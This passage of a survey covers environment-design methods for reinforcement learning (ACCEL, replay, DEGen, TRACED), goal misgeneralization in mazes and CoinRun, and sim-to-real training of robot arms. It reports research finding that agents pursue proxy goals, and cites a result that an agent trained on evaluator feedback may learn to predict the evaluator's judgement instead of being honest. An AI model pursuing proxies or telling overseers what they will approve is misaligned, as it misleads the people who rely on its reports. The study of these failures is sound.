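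Replay can only choose among mazes that the random generator produces. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, also makes small edits to stored mazes, such as adding or removing a block, and keeps the edited mazes with high estimated regret. It can therefore build a difficult maze over many edits, whereas a random generator would have to produce it in one draw.

In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) compared these algorithms on 12 test mazes. After 10,000 updates, ACCEL's agents succeeded in 54% of attempts, robust replay's in 45% and random generation's in 23%. After 20,000 updates, the figures were 60%, 65% and 41%. ACCEL's editing seems to have sped up early learning without improving the final result.

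### How estimates of regret mislead

The replay methods have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the agent's own attempts. Jiang and colleagues used two estimates, and both rely on the value network's predictions.

*Positive value loss* measures how much better an attempt went than the value network predicted. It counts any step that went worse than predicted as zero, then averages over all the steps in the attempt.

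*Maximum Monte Carlo* compares the predictions with the highest return the agent has ever had on that level:

(1/T) · Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t))

Here T is the length of the attempt, R_max is the highest return so far and V(s_t) is the predicted return at step t.

Suppose a maze allows a return of 0.8 but the agent always gets lost, so its regret is 0.8. If the value network has learned to predict 0 there, both estimates are also 0, just as they would be for an impossible maze. The mazes that the agent most needs to learn from may therefore never enter the store. The second estimate becomes useful once the agent has solved the maze by luck. With one success in ten attempts, the value network should predict about 0.08, and the estimate is about 0.72.

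Luck can also make the maximum Monte Carlo estimate of regret too high. In the slippery open grid, the best policy averages 5.6 but earns 6 whenever it doesn't slip. The estimate from the starting cell would stay near 0.4 even though the true regret is zero, so the algorithm could keep replaying a level that the agent can't improve on.

More generally, Rutherford and colleagues found in 2024 that the usual estimates of regret follow the agent's success rate more closely than its true regret, according to *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025). Mead and colleagues add that this biases training towards mazes the agent already solves most of the time.

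Rutherford and colleagues proposed choosing levels by learnability instead, defined as p(1 − p), where p is now the agent's success rate on the level. Learnability is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds one time in ten, and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails. An agent can learn most easily from levels where it sometimes succeeds, because it can compare its good attempts with its bad ones. Measuring p takes many attempts per level. Mead and colleagues' version scored 25,000 random levels at a time and kept the best 1,000.

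### A better estimate, and mazes built during the attempt

Mead and colleagues proposed another estimate, maximised negative advantage, which measures lost opportunities. Suppose the value network predicts 0.3 at the start of a maze and 0.7 when the agent comes near the goal, but the agent wanders off and the prediction falls to 0.2. This stretch contributes the size of the drop, 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The full formula averages such losses over many stretches of the attempt. Because an overconfident value network could give impossible mazes high scores, the algorithm sets the score to zero for any maze the agent has never solved. Like the earlier estimates, this one therefore misses solvable mazes that the agent has yet to solve.

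DEGen returns to PAIRED's idea of a network that builds mazes, but its network fills in each part of the maze just before the agent sees it. This lets the algorithm reward the network step by step. A network that builds the whole maze in advance gets a single score at the end, which makes it hard to determine which blocks mattered.

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded on hand-designed test levels, averaged over eight training runs. All the methods had the same number of updates.

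| How levels were chosen | Ordinary mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban | Hours (ordinary mazes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 76% | 52% | 0% | 11.3 |
| Learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% | 10.9 |
| Replay, positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% | 6.9 |
| Replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 83% | 29% | 36% | 6.9 |
| Replay, negative advantage | 92% | 84% | 36% | 6.9 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 87% | 45% | 16% | 5.7 |
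| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 86% | 72% | 51% | 5.7 |
| ACCEL, negative advantage | 91% | 90% | 21% | 5.7 |
| DEGen, negative advantage | 96% | 93% | 49% | 25.8 |

On ordinary mazes, many of the differences are small compared with their standard errors, which are between 1 and 5 percentage points. The methods differ much more clearly on the mazes with keys. Replay with either of the older estimates did worse there than random generation, so choosing levels by a bad estimate can be worse than using random ones. The same algorithm reached 84% with the new estimate, compared with 29% or less with the older ones.

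Learnability beat random generation on both kinds of maze in about the same number of hours. It also beat replay with the older estimates, but it did not beat ACCEL with maximum Monte Carlo on the mazes with keys. In Sokoban it failed almost completely, and the new estimate did badly with ACCEL. Mead and colleagues suggest that the few solvable random Sokoban levels are already hard, so an estimate that favours hard levels helps less. ACCEL with maximum Monte Carlo does well in Sokoban, probably because its edits can add one box at a time.

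DEGen's advantage is clearest in large mazes. With all three methods using the new estimate and training on 21-by-21-cell mazes with keys, DEGen's agents succeeded in 80% of test attempts, compared with 43% for replay and 31% for ACCEL. When the training mazes were 17 by 17, DEGen and replay were nearly level, at 78% and 77%. DEGen took about four times as long to train, so replay may be the better choice for small mazes. When DEGen's network maximized either of the older estimates, its agents did no better than those trained on random mazes. A network that can build any maze is probably better at exploiting a flawed score than a method that only picks from random ones.

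### Random generation with equal computing time

Comparing methods after equal numbers of updates can make the more elaborate ones look better than they are, because scoring and editing levels takes extra time. Cho and colleagues report training times for their 12 test mazes, which allow a fairer comparison.

| Method | Updates | Hours | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random generation | 20,000 | 12.4 | 41% |
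| ACCEL | 10,000 | 12.9 | 54% |
| TRACED | 10,000 | 13.8 | 66% |
| Robust replay | 10,000 | 14.9 | 45% |

With equal updates, robust replay led random generation by 22 points. With roughly equal time, it led by only 4, which could be chance, since the standard errors are 3 to 5 points. ACCEL still led random generation by 13 points and TRACED by 25. Comparing the methods by simulator steps gives similar results, because all four rows represent between 82 and 93 million steps. How long each method takes depends on the software, however. In Mead and colleagues' experiments, random generation took longer than replay, so extra computing time can't explain why replay did better there.

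Cho and colleagues' method, TRACED, changes how ACCEL scores its mazes. It trains a second network to predict what the agent will see after each action, and adds this network's error to the positive value loss. Cho and colleagues reason that poor predictions of what actions do can lead to poor estimates of future reward. TRACED also gives a bonus to mazes when training on them seems to help with other mazes, measured by how far the estimated difficulty of the next mazes falls. This bonus is crude because every maze in a training batch gets the same credit.

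The prediction error accounts for most of the improvement. In a comparison with five training runs per version, ACCEL alone solved 49% of attempts, compared with 65% when the prediction error was added, 40% when the bonus was added, and 70% with both, which is the full TRACED method. Cho and colleagues stopped TRACED at 10,000 updates because its performance fluctuated after that point in a longer run, and choosing the stopping point this way may favour TRACED.

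TRACED's lead over random generation was larger on a simulated two-legged walker that had to cross stairs, pits and rough ground. After about 36 hours of training each, TRACED's agents completed 36% of attempts, compared with 3% for agents trained on random terrain.

The random baseline has also become stronger since 2020. Agents trained on randomly generated mazes never solved Labyrinth in Dennis and colleagues' tests, but they solved it 58% of the time after 20,000 updates in tests by Cho and colleagues. Some of PAIRED's original advantage may therefore have come from comparing it with a weak baseline.

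### When most random levels are impossible

ATLAS, a method from Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, varies the agent's instructions along with the maze. One instruction is to go to a ball and then to a red square. If a generator draws instructions and mazes separately, many instructions mention objects that aren't in the maze, and only 2.7% of the pairs are solvable. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost nothing. Agents trained with replay or ACCEL, which filtered out the impossible pairs and kept difficult ones, did well on the same distribution.

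The researchers then changed the generator so that instructions mentioned only objects in the maze. This raised the share of solvable levels to 83.4%, and agents trained on randomly generated levels caught up with those trained by the other methods, solving about 92% of 150 hand-designed problems. Replay and ACCEL gained only 1 to 3%. In this case, most of the benefit of choosing levels by regret came from avoiding impossible ones, so a designer who can write a better generator may not need to choose levels by regret.

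ACCEL's edits could also replace the varied generator. A version of ACCEL that started from single rooms with one object and one-step instructions built up problems that trained agents about as well. Making one edit at a time instead of seven to ten reduced performance by about 40%.

### Training a new agent with only 50 mazes

The algorithms described so far assume that the simulator can supply as many levels as the agent needs. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, limited each agent to 50 levels. Their method, SHED, trains a teacher that receives the agent's scores on ten fixed mazes and chooses the size and structure of the next training maze. ChatGPT draws the maze from this description. The teacher earns a reward when the ten scores rise, with a penalty if the gains are uneven. Each of the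 teacher's decisions requires a whole round of training, so a generative model supplies additional synthetic examples of how agents respond to mazes.

In five runs, SHED's agents scored higher on unseen mazes than those trained with random generation, PAIRED or ACCEL. Without the synthetic examples, the teacher only matched ACCEL. The comparison favours SHED, because each agent had only 1,000 updates, whereas the original ACCEL experiments used 30,000. SHED's teacher was also trained on 50 earlier agents, which took 2,500 training environments, so the method makes sense only when training many agents.

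### How new the test mazes are

SHED's test mazes came from a random generator, so they are an easy test. The hand-designed mazes are harder, because random blocks would almost never form a labyrinth. But they contain the same kinds of walls and goals as the training mazes, and the agent moves in the same way. In experiments by Cho and colleagues and by Mead and colleagues, the agent sees only 5 by 5 cells at a time, so a long corridor looks much the same in any maze. Dennis and colleagues point out that PAIRED's training mazes produced views like those in the test mazes, although the adversary had been given no description of a maze.

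Cho and colleagues ran a more demanding test by training agents on mazes of 15 by 15 cells and testing them on much larger ones. At 51 by 51, TRACED's agents solved the maze in 27% of attempts, compared with 20% for ACCEL's agents, which had twice as many training updates, and 2% for agents trained on random mazes. At 100 by 100, no method exceeded 14%, and the differences among the leading methods could easily be due to chance.

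None of these maze tests changed how the agent's actions work. Jiang and colleagues warn that their methods can't be expected to produce robust policies if the features the algorithm can vary don't match what changes in the target environment. An algorithm that only moves walls will not prepare an agent for a slippery floor, however well it estimates regret. It can also expose an agent that has learned a proxy goal only if the features it varies let it build levels where the proxy and the intended goal require different actions.

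## Moving the cheese: variants that separate the intended goal from a proxy

Suppose a simulated mouse earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, and the cheese is almost always in the top left corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner then earn nearly the same reward, so a mouse that has learned to go to the corner looks well trained. If someone moves the cheese, the mouse still navigates the maze skilfully, but it goes to the corner instead of the cheese.

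This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The policy keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue a proxy goal. An agent that pushes against a new wall until the episode ends has a different problem, because it no longer acts competently. Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly written reward, since the mouse was always rewarded for cheese and now scores badly by that measure.

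When an agent pursues the wrong goal, competence can make the outcome worse. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and often trained alongside a bot that knew the order. When the bot was replaced with one that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and incurred repeated penalties. Although the agent could observe the penalties, it did far worse than a random policy.

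### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

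A program generated a new arrangement of obstacles for each training level. This variety taught the agent to run and jump reliably, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random position in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and higher percentages helped further.

The success rate alone can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a repeat of the experiment, the standard agent got the coin in 59% of the changed levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

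### When a nearly optimal policy can have the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out how many such levels training needs. They classify levels by comparing an intended goal with a proxy:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is an example.
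- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best intended return by more than C. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing for some C.

The word "some" matters because a mouse heading for the corner may happen to cross the cheese. The constant C also makes the failure measurable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' definition requires low reward in the new environment but doesn't specify what counts as low.

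Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in later use. The dangerous case is a small α and a large β. The first theorem concerns training that maximizes average return, as domain randomization does. It assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training could stop at a policy that is optimal for the proxy in later use and loses more than βC of the intended return there.

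The proof constructs a policy that always pursues the proxy. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. Suppose ε = 0.02 and C = 0.8. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, the corner-seeking mouse loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may produce it. If the cheese is away from the corner in 10% of mazes, the mouse loses more than 0.08 on average, which is too far from the best policy.

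The theorem shows only that such a policy can pass. Whether training finds it also depends on which goal the network learns more easily.

### Why minimizing the largest regret helps

The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, then its return in later use is within ε of the best possible, whatever α and β are. The proof has three steps:

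1. The policy can observe the whole level, so one policy can be optimal in every level. Its regret is zero everywhere.
2. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy within ε of it has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels.
3. The levels met in later use are one such mixture.

A corner-seeking mouse does worst in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so an adversary that selects mazes for high regret will keep choosing those until the mouse changes its behaviour. This works without anyone having to specify the proxy.

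The proof is short because it starts from a strong premise, that the policy has low regret on every possible mixture. Such a policy must do well on the mixture it later encounters. The hard part is finding the policy, which is left to the training algorithm. If the adversary is imperfect but always comes within η of the highest regret, the bound on the loss grows only from ε to ε + η.

Hidden information can weaken the minimax regret guarantee much more. Suppose some levels have two identical doors with the cheese behind one of them, and the mouse gets only one try. If the adversary can choose these levels, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 0.5. A policy that needlessly loses 0.5 in ordinary mazes can therefore still count as a minimax regret policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to their bound for this unavoidable regret. The term matters for simulators that hide friction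 or mass from the policy.

An adversary that minimizes return doesn't give the same protection. In the cheese mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that about 80% of the levels this adversary stored were impossible to solve, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. Agents trained with this adversary did badly even in ordinary mazes.

### How rare the decisive levels can be

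Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid worlds, each 13 by 13 cells with random walls. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and evaluated the agents on levels from the distinguishing generator.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that random sampling needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
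| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish, which usually holds the cheese | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that collects all the keys first wastes time. When training included too few distinguishing levels, agents still did well in ordinary levels but successfully pursued the proxy of collecting keys in distinguishing ones. This confirms that they had learned the wrong goal rather than simply failing at the right one.

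The regret-based methods were robust replay, which stores random levels with high regret, and ACCEL, which also edits them. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. The strongest combination was ACCEL with exact regret, for which a program solved each level to find the best possible return. This combination worked in all three worlds at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

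A training run in the cheese mazes used 200 million steps, in batches of 256 simulators running for 128 steps each. If each batch uses 256 new mazes, the run generates about 1.6 million, of which only about 16 come from the distinguishing generator. With random sampling, the policy trains on each of these only once, and briefly. ACCEL can store a useful maze, replay it and make altered copies that keep the cheese where it is, so a few of these mazes can make up a large part of training.

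The regret-based methods took about twice as long to train on the cheese mazes, so random sampling should also be tested with more training time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this in Cheese on a Dish, extending random sampling to 1.5 billion steps. At a share of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish, which fits the first theorem, since longer training should reduce ε. At lower shares, random sampling still did worse than most regret-based methods had done in 200 million steps.

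The thresholds in the table depend on how easy the proxy is to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had made the dish easier to learn by encoding its position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's only once. When they encoded both once, all the methods were fairly robust even at small shares. With more copies of the dish's position, random sampling became much more likely to fail, while the regret-based methods changed little. A designer therefore can't apply the 2% from CoinRun to another simulator where the proxy may be easier to learn.

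How far the cheese moves during training matters, as well as how often it moves. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse on mazes where the cheese was always within a region around the top right corner. The mouse kept using location as a guide unless the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in the cheese's position. Agents trained with the more advanced methods reached the cheese in more of these positions, but some still failed in others. The maps of these results each show a single trained agent, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

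### Edits that can move the cheese

When no training level distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, the main version of ACCEL failed, as did every other method. Its edits could add walls or move the mouse but could not move the cheese, so it could not create mazes that separated the two goals.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried other kinds of edit. In one version, every edited maze ended with the cheese in a random position. The adversary then found the mazes that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and training on them prevented the failure even when α was zero. The designer had supplied these mazes through the editing tool, and the adversary only had to identify them as useful, so the result doesn't mean that an agent can learn the right goal without them.

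Another version placed the cheese away from the corner only as often as the original generator did, and otherwise put it back in the corner. It did worse than the version that never moved the cheese, probably because most edited copies of a useful maze had the cheese in the corner again. When levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy are rare, an editing tool should therefore either create them often or preserve the ones it finds.

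### When estimated regret picks the wrong levels

Computing exact regret requires a program that can solve every level. The practical alternative in these experiments was to estimate regret as the agent's highest return so far on a level minus its latest average return. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests.

Like maximum Monte Carlo, this estimate misses levels where the agent has never succeeded by luck. Lucky successes are common in a level with 10 chests but much rarer with only 3, so the adversary tends to pass over the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility then becomes a disadvantage, because its edits steer training further towards the levels the estimate wrongly favours. Mead and colleagues' newer estimate did much better on mazes with a key and a door, but those tests measured whether agents could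 solve the mazes, not which of two goals they pursued.

Regret estimates that rely on the value network may have a further problem in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that the network predicted high returns near the end of a level whether or not the coin was there. Suppose the agent once got a moved coin by luck, for a best return of 10, and now runs past it while the value network still predicts nearly 10. Subtracting the prediction from the best return gives an estimated regret near zero, although the true regret is 10. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' estimate avoids this error because it subtracts measured returns.

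The value network and the policy had learned different proxies. The network's predictions peaked just before the wall at the end of the level, but when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. What the value network predicts therefore does not reliably show what the policy will do.

### Changes that nobody thought to include

Both theorems take the set of possible levels as given, but moving the cheese separates only some pairs of goals. A mouse trained on yellow cheese in every position might still have learned to seek yellow things rather than cheese.

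Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at random places in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is wrong by the training reward alone, because training never separated colour from shape. The designer has to decide whether colour or shape matters and build levels that separate them.

Sometimes the variation missing from training is simple, such as longer episodes. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid with monsters, where shields gave protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Training on 100-step episodes solved the problem because the agent then experienced a grid without monsters. But Shah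 and colleagues warn that designers can't expect to anticipate every feature that stays fixed in training and changes later.

It would help to know in advance which proxies an agent is likely to learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to seek one object, such as a red cross, then trained some of them to seek a second. They tested which object each agent chose in 276 pairs. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

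Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, whereas colour had more influence in the yellow gem experiment. The two experiments used different objects and training, so there is no simple rule yet for predicting which feature will matter more.

Brown and Young explain the choices with a model in which an object's appeal is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the goal's appeal to a fixed level, and more salient features receive more of the increase. Suppose the level is 5 and shape receives four fifths of any increase. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 1. If the goal then becomes a black cross, its appeal is already 4, so training adds only 1, of which "black" receives 0.2. An agent trained on black crosses from the start would give "black" a value of 1.

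A corner could block learning about cheese in a similar way. If going to the corner already earns nearly the full reward, little error is left for the mouse to learn from about the cheese. Brown and Young also found that values from the first stage persisted through the second, which may be a reason to include levels that separate the cheese from the corner from the beginning. The effect of order is probably modest, though, since a version of their model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well. They also trained each agent only once, with one algorithm and one kind of network.

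### Levels where the reward doesn't favour the intended goal

The other main assumption is that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. This is easy to arrange in a grid world, where the program stores the cheese's position, but harder when a person or another model judges success. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to predict the evaluator's judgement instead of being honest, even if every judgement during training was correct.

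Suppose the reward comes from a camera-based detector that misclassifies yellow blocks as cheese. Only mazes with a yellow block can separate "reach the cheese" from "reach whatever the detector classifies as cheese". If the block is closer than the cheese, a mouse that goes to the block has no measured regret, while one that goes to the cheese does. A regret-maximizing adversary would then train the mouse to prefer the block.

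One response is to use the changed levels without their rewards. *CoinRun* reports that an agent called ACE learned to pursue the coin when it kept learning in levels with moved coins but received no reward information there. The designer doesn't need a correct reward for those levels, but still has to produce the levels.

A reward can also be correct and still fail to penalize the proxy. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer factual questions and mathematics problems using web search and a Python interpreter. In one experiment, they added an irrelevant source label to every factual question. When they later put the label on grade-school mathematics problems, the model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the label. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without.

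If the reward depends only on the final answer, these needless searches cause almost no regret, so an adversary would be unlikely to choose the problems that reveal them. Yang and colleagues instead subtracted half a point for each tool call that a second model judged unnecessary. After training with this penalty, the model searched on only 0.2% of the labelled problems.

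## Variants of real scenes for robot arms

A designer who wants to train a robot arm on variants of a particular kitchen first has to recreate that kitchen in a simulator. Nobody has already specified what the kitchen contains, as someone has for the mazes that a program can generate by the thousands.

*Automated Creation of Digital Cousins for Robust Policy Learning* (Dai, Wong and colleagues, 2024) proposed training policies in digital cousins, which are simulated scenes that loosely copy a real one. A cousin of a cabinet has a similar layout of doors, drawers and handles, but its material and details can differ. One real scene can have many cousins, which can serve as training variants. The more obvious choice is a digital twin, which matches the real scene as closely as possible, but a twin takes a lot of work to build and gives the policy only one cabinet and one set of cups to practise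 with.

### From one photograph to many simulated rooms

Dai and colleagues' program needs a single colour photograph. It works in three steps:

1. Find the objects. A language model that can read images lists what the photograph contains. A second model outlines each object, and a third estimates the distance to every pixel. Together they give each object a rough position and size in three dimensions.
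2. Choose the cousins. The program searches a library of thousands of simulated objects, first by category name and then by appearance. To compare appearances, it uses DINOv2, a network that converts images into numerical features. The closer the features, the closer the cousin.
3. Assemble the scene. The program puts each cousin where the original stood, scales it to the same size, attaches wall-mounted objects to the wall and separates objects that overlap.

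The first step takes about 7 seconds per object, choosing one cousin takes about 20 seconds, and assembly takes less than 30 seconds. A scene with ten objects therefore takes about five minutes.

A program also generates the demonstrations, so no person has to. It runs scripted skills for opening, closing, picking up and placing, which use the exact positions of handles and hinges from the simulator. It varies the positions and sizes of the objects, discards the failed attempts, and trains a policy to copy the rest.

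### Testing twins against cousins

Dai and colleagues tested the policies on the door of a real IKEA cabinet, without any further training.

| Training scenes | Success in simulation | Success on the real cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Twin | 100% | 25% |
| Twin, with wider variation in position and size | 70% | 55% |
| Twin and cousins | 92% | 95% |
| Cousins only | 94% | 90% |

The policy trained only on cousins had never practised on a copy of this cabinet, yet it opened the door far more often than the policy trained on the twin. Dai and colleagues suggest that the variation among the cousins covered the errors in the simulated cabinet and in the robot's sensors. Even a carefully built twin has such errors, and a policy trained only on that twin can come to depend on them. As with OpenAI's robot hand, success in simulation predicted real success poorly.

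Each real success rate comes from 20 trials on one cabinet, so 90% and 95% differ by a single trial. The difference between 25% and 90% is too large to be chance.

The next table gives average success over six runs in one of the simulated cabinet-opening tasks. Every policy trained on the same total number of demonstrations, divided equally among its training cabinets. None of the cousin policies had trained on the test cabinets.

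| Test cabinet | Twin | 2 cousins | 4 cousins | 8 cousins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 93% | 91% | 89% | 88% |
| Second in similarity | 88% | 92% | 93% | 91% |
| Sixth in similarity | 49% | 91% | 93% | 91% |
| A very different cabinet | 48% | 54% | 62% | 57% |

Training on cousins lowered the success rate by a few points on the original cabinet but raised it by more than 40 points on the cabinet ranked sixth in similarity. The gain was much smaller on the very different cabinet. The result also depends on which cabinets are tested. When a language model helped rank them, a different cabinet came sixth. The twin policy opened that one 89% of the time, and the advantage of the cousins nearly disappeared.

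### SimFoundry's three kinds of cousin

Dai and colleagues could use only cousins that were already in their library. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) generates new ones from a video of the scene. It picks out one object at a time, removes it from the picture and fills in what was behind it, until only the background is left. Generative models turn each object's image into a three-dimensional shape and infer how any doors or drawers move. Another model estimates the object's mass and friction. Reconstruction takes about five minutes per object, and the finished twin runs in an ordinary physics engine.

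SimFoundry then varies the twin in three ways:

- **Object cousins** change an object but keep its use. The system divides a mug into its body and handle, for example, and asks a model for realistic changes to the shape, structure or surface of each part. It edits the mug's picture, checks that the result could plausibly exist, and builds a new shape from it.
- **Scene cousins** change how objects are arranged. A spoon to the right of a plate might move to the left of it or on top of it. The system can also add distracting objects.
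- **Task cousins** keep the objects and change the goal. A model proposes tasks, such as putting a marker in a cup, and writes each goal as a condition that the simulator can check.

A person demonstrates a task 10 to 15 times by remote control. A program called MimicGen then splices pieces of these demonstrations together to make many more, while the simulator varies materials and the camera's position. Comparing twins with cousins therefore measures what cousins add to ordinary domain randomization.

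The table gives success rates in percent, first for policies trained on the twin alone, then for policies trained on the twin and nine object cousins. "Unseen" objects did not appear in training.

| Robot and task | Simulated, original | Simulated, unseen | Real, original | Real, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms, stack dishes | 83 → 92 | 43 → 66 | 39 → 43 | 21 → 42 |
| Two arms, put pot on stove | 85 → 100 | 17 → 93 | 91 → 99 | 14 → 64 |
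| Two arms, throw away a cup | 97 → 97 | 97 → 94 | 0 → 28 | 2 → 8 |
| One arm, stack dishes | 80 → 88 | 64 → 92 | 88 → 96 | 88 → 100 |
| One arm, put marker in drawer | 20 → 60 | 8 → 28 | 4 → 20 | 4 → 4 |
| One arm, throw away a cup | 8 → 48 | 4 → 48 | 0 → 20 | 0 → 8 |

On the real robots, cousins raised average success from 37% to 51% with the original objects and from about 22% to 38% with unseen ones. In simulation, the gain with unseen objects was about twice as large. Each figure comes from about 25 trials, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance, but their direction is consistent. More data can't explain the two-armed robot's gains, because its policies always trained on 1,000 demonstrations in total.

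Simulated tests can be very misleading. When the two-armed robot had to throw away a cup, the policy trained on the twin succeeded 97% of the time with unseen objects in simulation but almost never in reality. The failure had little to do with unfamiliar objects, and the simulated tests did not reveal it.

Ranawaka and colleagues tested scene and task cousins on the one-armed robot's three tasks. Scene cousins raised average success from 36% to 49% in the original layout and from 9% to 39% in new ones. Replacing some demonstrations with ones of 13 related tasks raised success in the original layout from 36% to 76%. The paper's abstract describes these as real-world gains, but its detailed results are from simulation.

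A separate experiment did test varied tasks on a real robot. The researchers further trained π0.5, a general-purpose model for controlling robots, in simulation on 13 tasks generated for one cluttered table. Its success rate on those tasks rose from 28% to about 45%. On seven other tasks at the same table, it rose from 26% to 29% at best, so training on more tasks did little to prepare the robot for new ones.

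Real demonstrations still helped. When π0.5 was trained to throw away a cup, it succeeded on the real robot 20% of the time after training on simulated data alone, 48% on real demonstrations alone, and 96% on both.

### How many scenes to use

More cousins did not always help. When Ranawaka and colleagues trained the two-armed robot with zero, one, three and nine cousins of the pot, its success rate with unseen real pots was 14%, 38%, 16% and 64%. Some of this variation is probably chance, but if the total number of demonstrations is fixed, each new cousin also leaves fewer demonstrations of the others.

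Similarity to the real scene matters too. Dai and colleagues trained some policies on every suitable object in the three closest categories. These policies did much worse than the twin policy on the original object and had consistently low success on the other objects.

Older evidence from navigation more strongly supports using many scenes. In 2022, Deitke and colleagues introduced ProcTHOR, a program that generates furnished houses for simulated robots. They trained agents to find objects in 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of these houses, and success in unfamiliar houses improved as the number grew. Mediratta and colleagues' results in Procgen also support this, since more training levels helped but more data from the same levels didn't.

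These findings are compatible because they come from different tests. A navigation agent that must work in any house benefits from thousands of floor plans, while an arm that must open one cabinet, or cabinets much like it, needs variants similar to that cabinet. Dai and colleagues got most of the benefit from two cousins.

### Five changes, tested separately on a real robot

Cousins change many things at once, so we can't tell from them which changes matter. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, studied five of these changes separately, running more than 10,000 trials on a real two-armed robot. Their policies were based on OpenVLA-OFT, an existing vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The researchers trained it on simulated demonstrations of five tasks, with no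 real demonstrations of those tasks.

Each training set contained 100 demonstrations per task. Depending on the set, the simulator varied:

- the textures of the walls and table, from a library of 11,000
- irrelevant objects on the table
- the colour and position of the lights
- the position of the camera, by up to 1 cm
- the height of the table, by up to 3 cm either way

The simulator drew new values at the start of each episode. In the real tests, the researchers changed the tabletop pattern, the lighting, the irrelevant objects or the task objects, one at a time, and placed the task objects in several positions. The table gives success rates on the real robot. I calculated the averages from the five tasks.

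| Varied in training | Press bell | Place cup | Hammer block | Stack bowls | Lift bottles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 26.2% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects | 3.1% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 27.3% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.3% | 8.6% | 4.6% | 31.5% | 7.3% | 12.9% |
| Background | 11.5% | 10.2% | 2.7% | 40.4% | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| Camera | 23.5% | 17.5% | 4.6% | 42.3% | 16.2% | 20.8% |
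| Table height | 36.9% | 24.8% | 6.5% | 49.6% | 15.4% | 26.6% |
| Height, camera, irrelevant objects | 40.0% | 26.3% | 6.5% | 52.7% | 16.5% | 28.4% |
| Height, camera, lighting | 44.2% | 27.9% | 7.3% | 54.6% | 20.0% | 30.8% |
| Height, camera, background | 47.7% | 33.5% | 8.5% | 60.0% | 21.2% | 34.2% |
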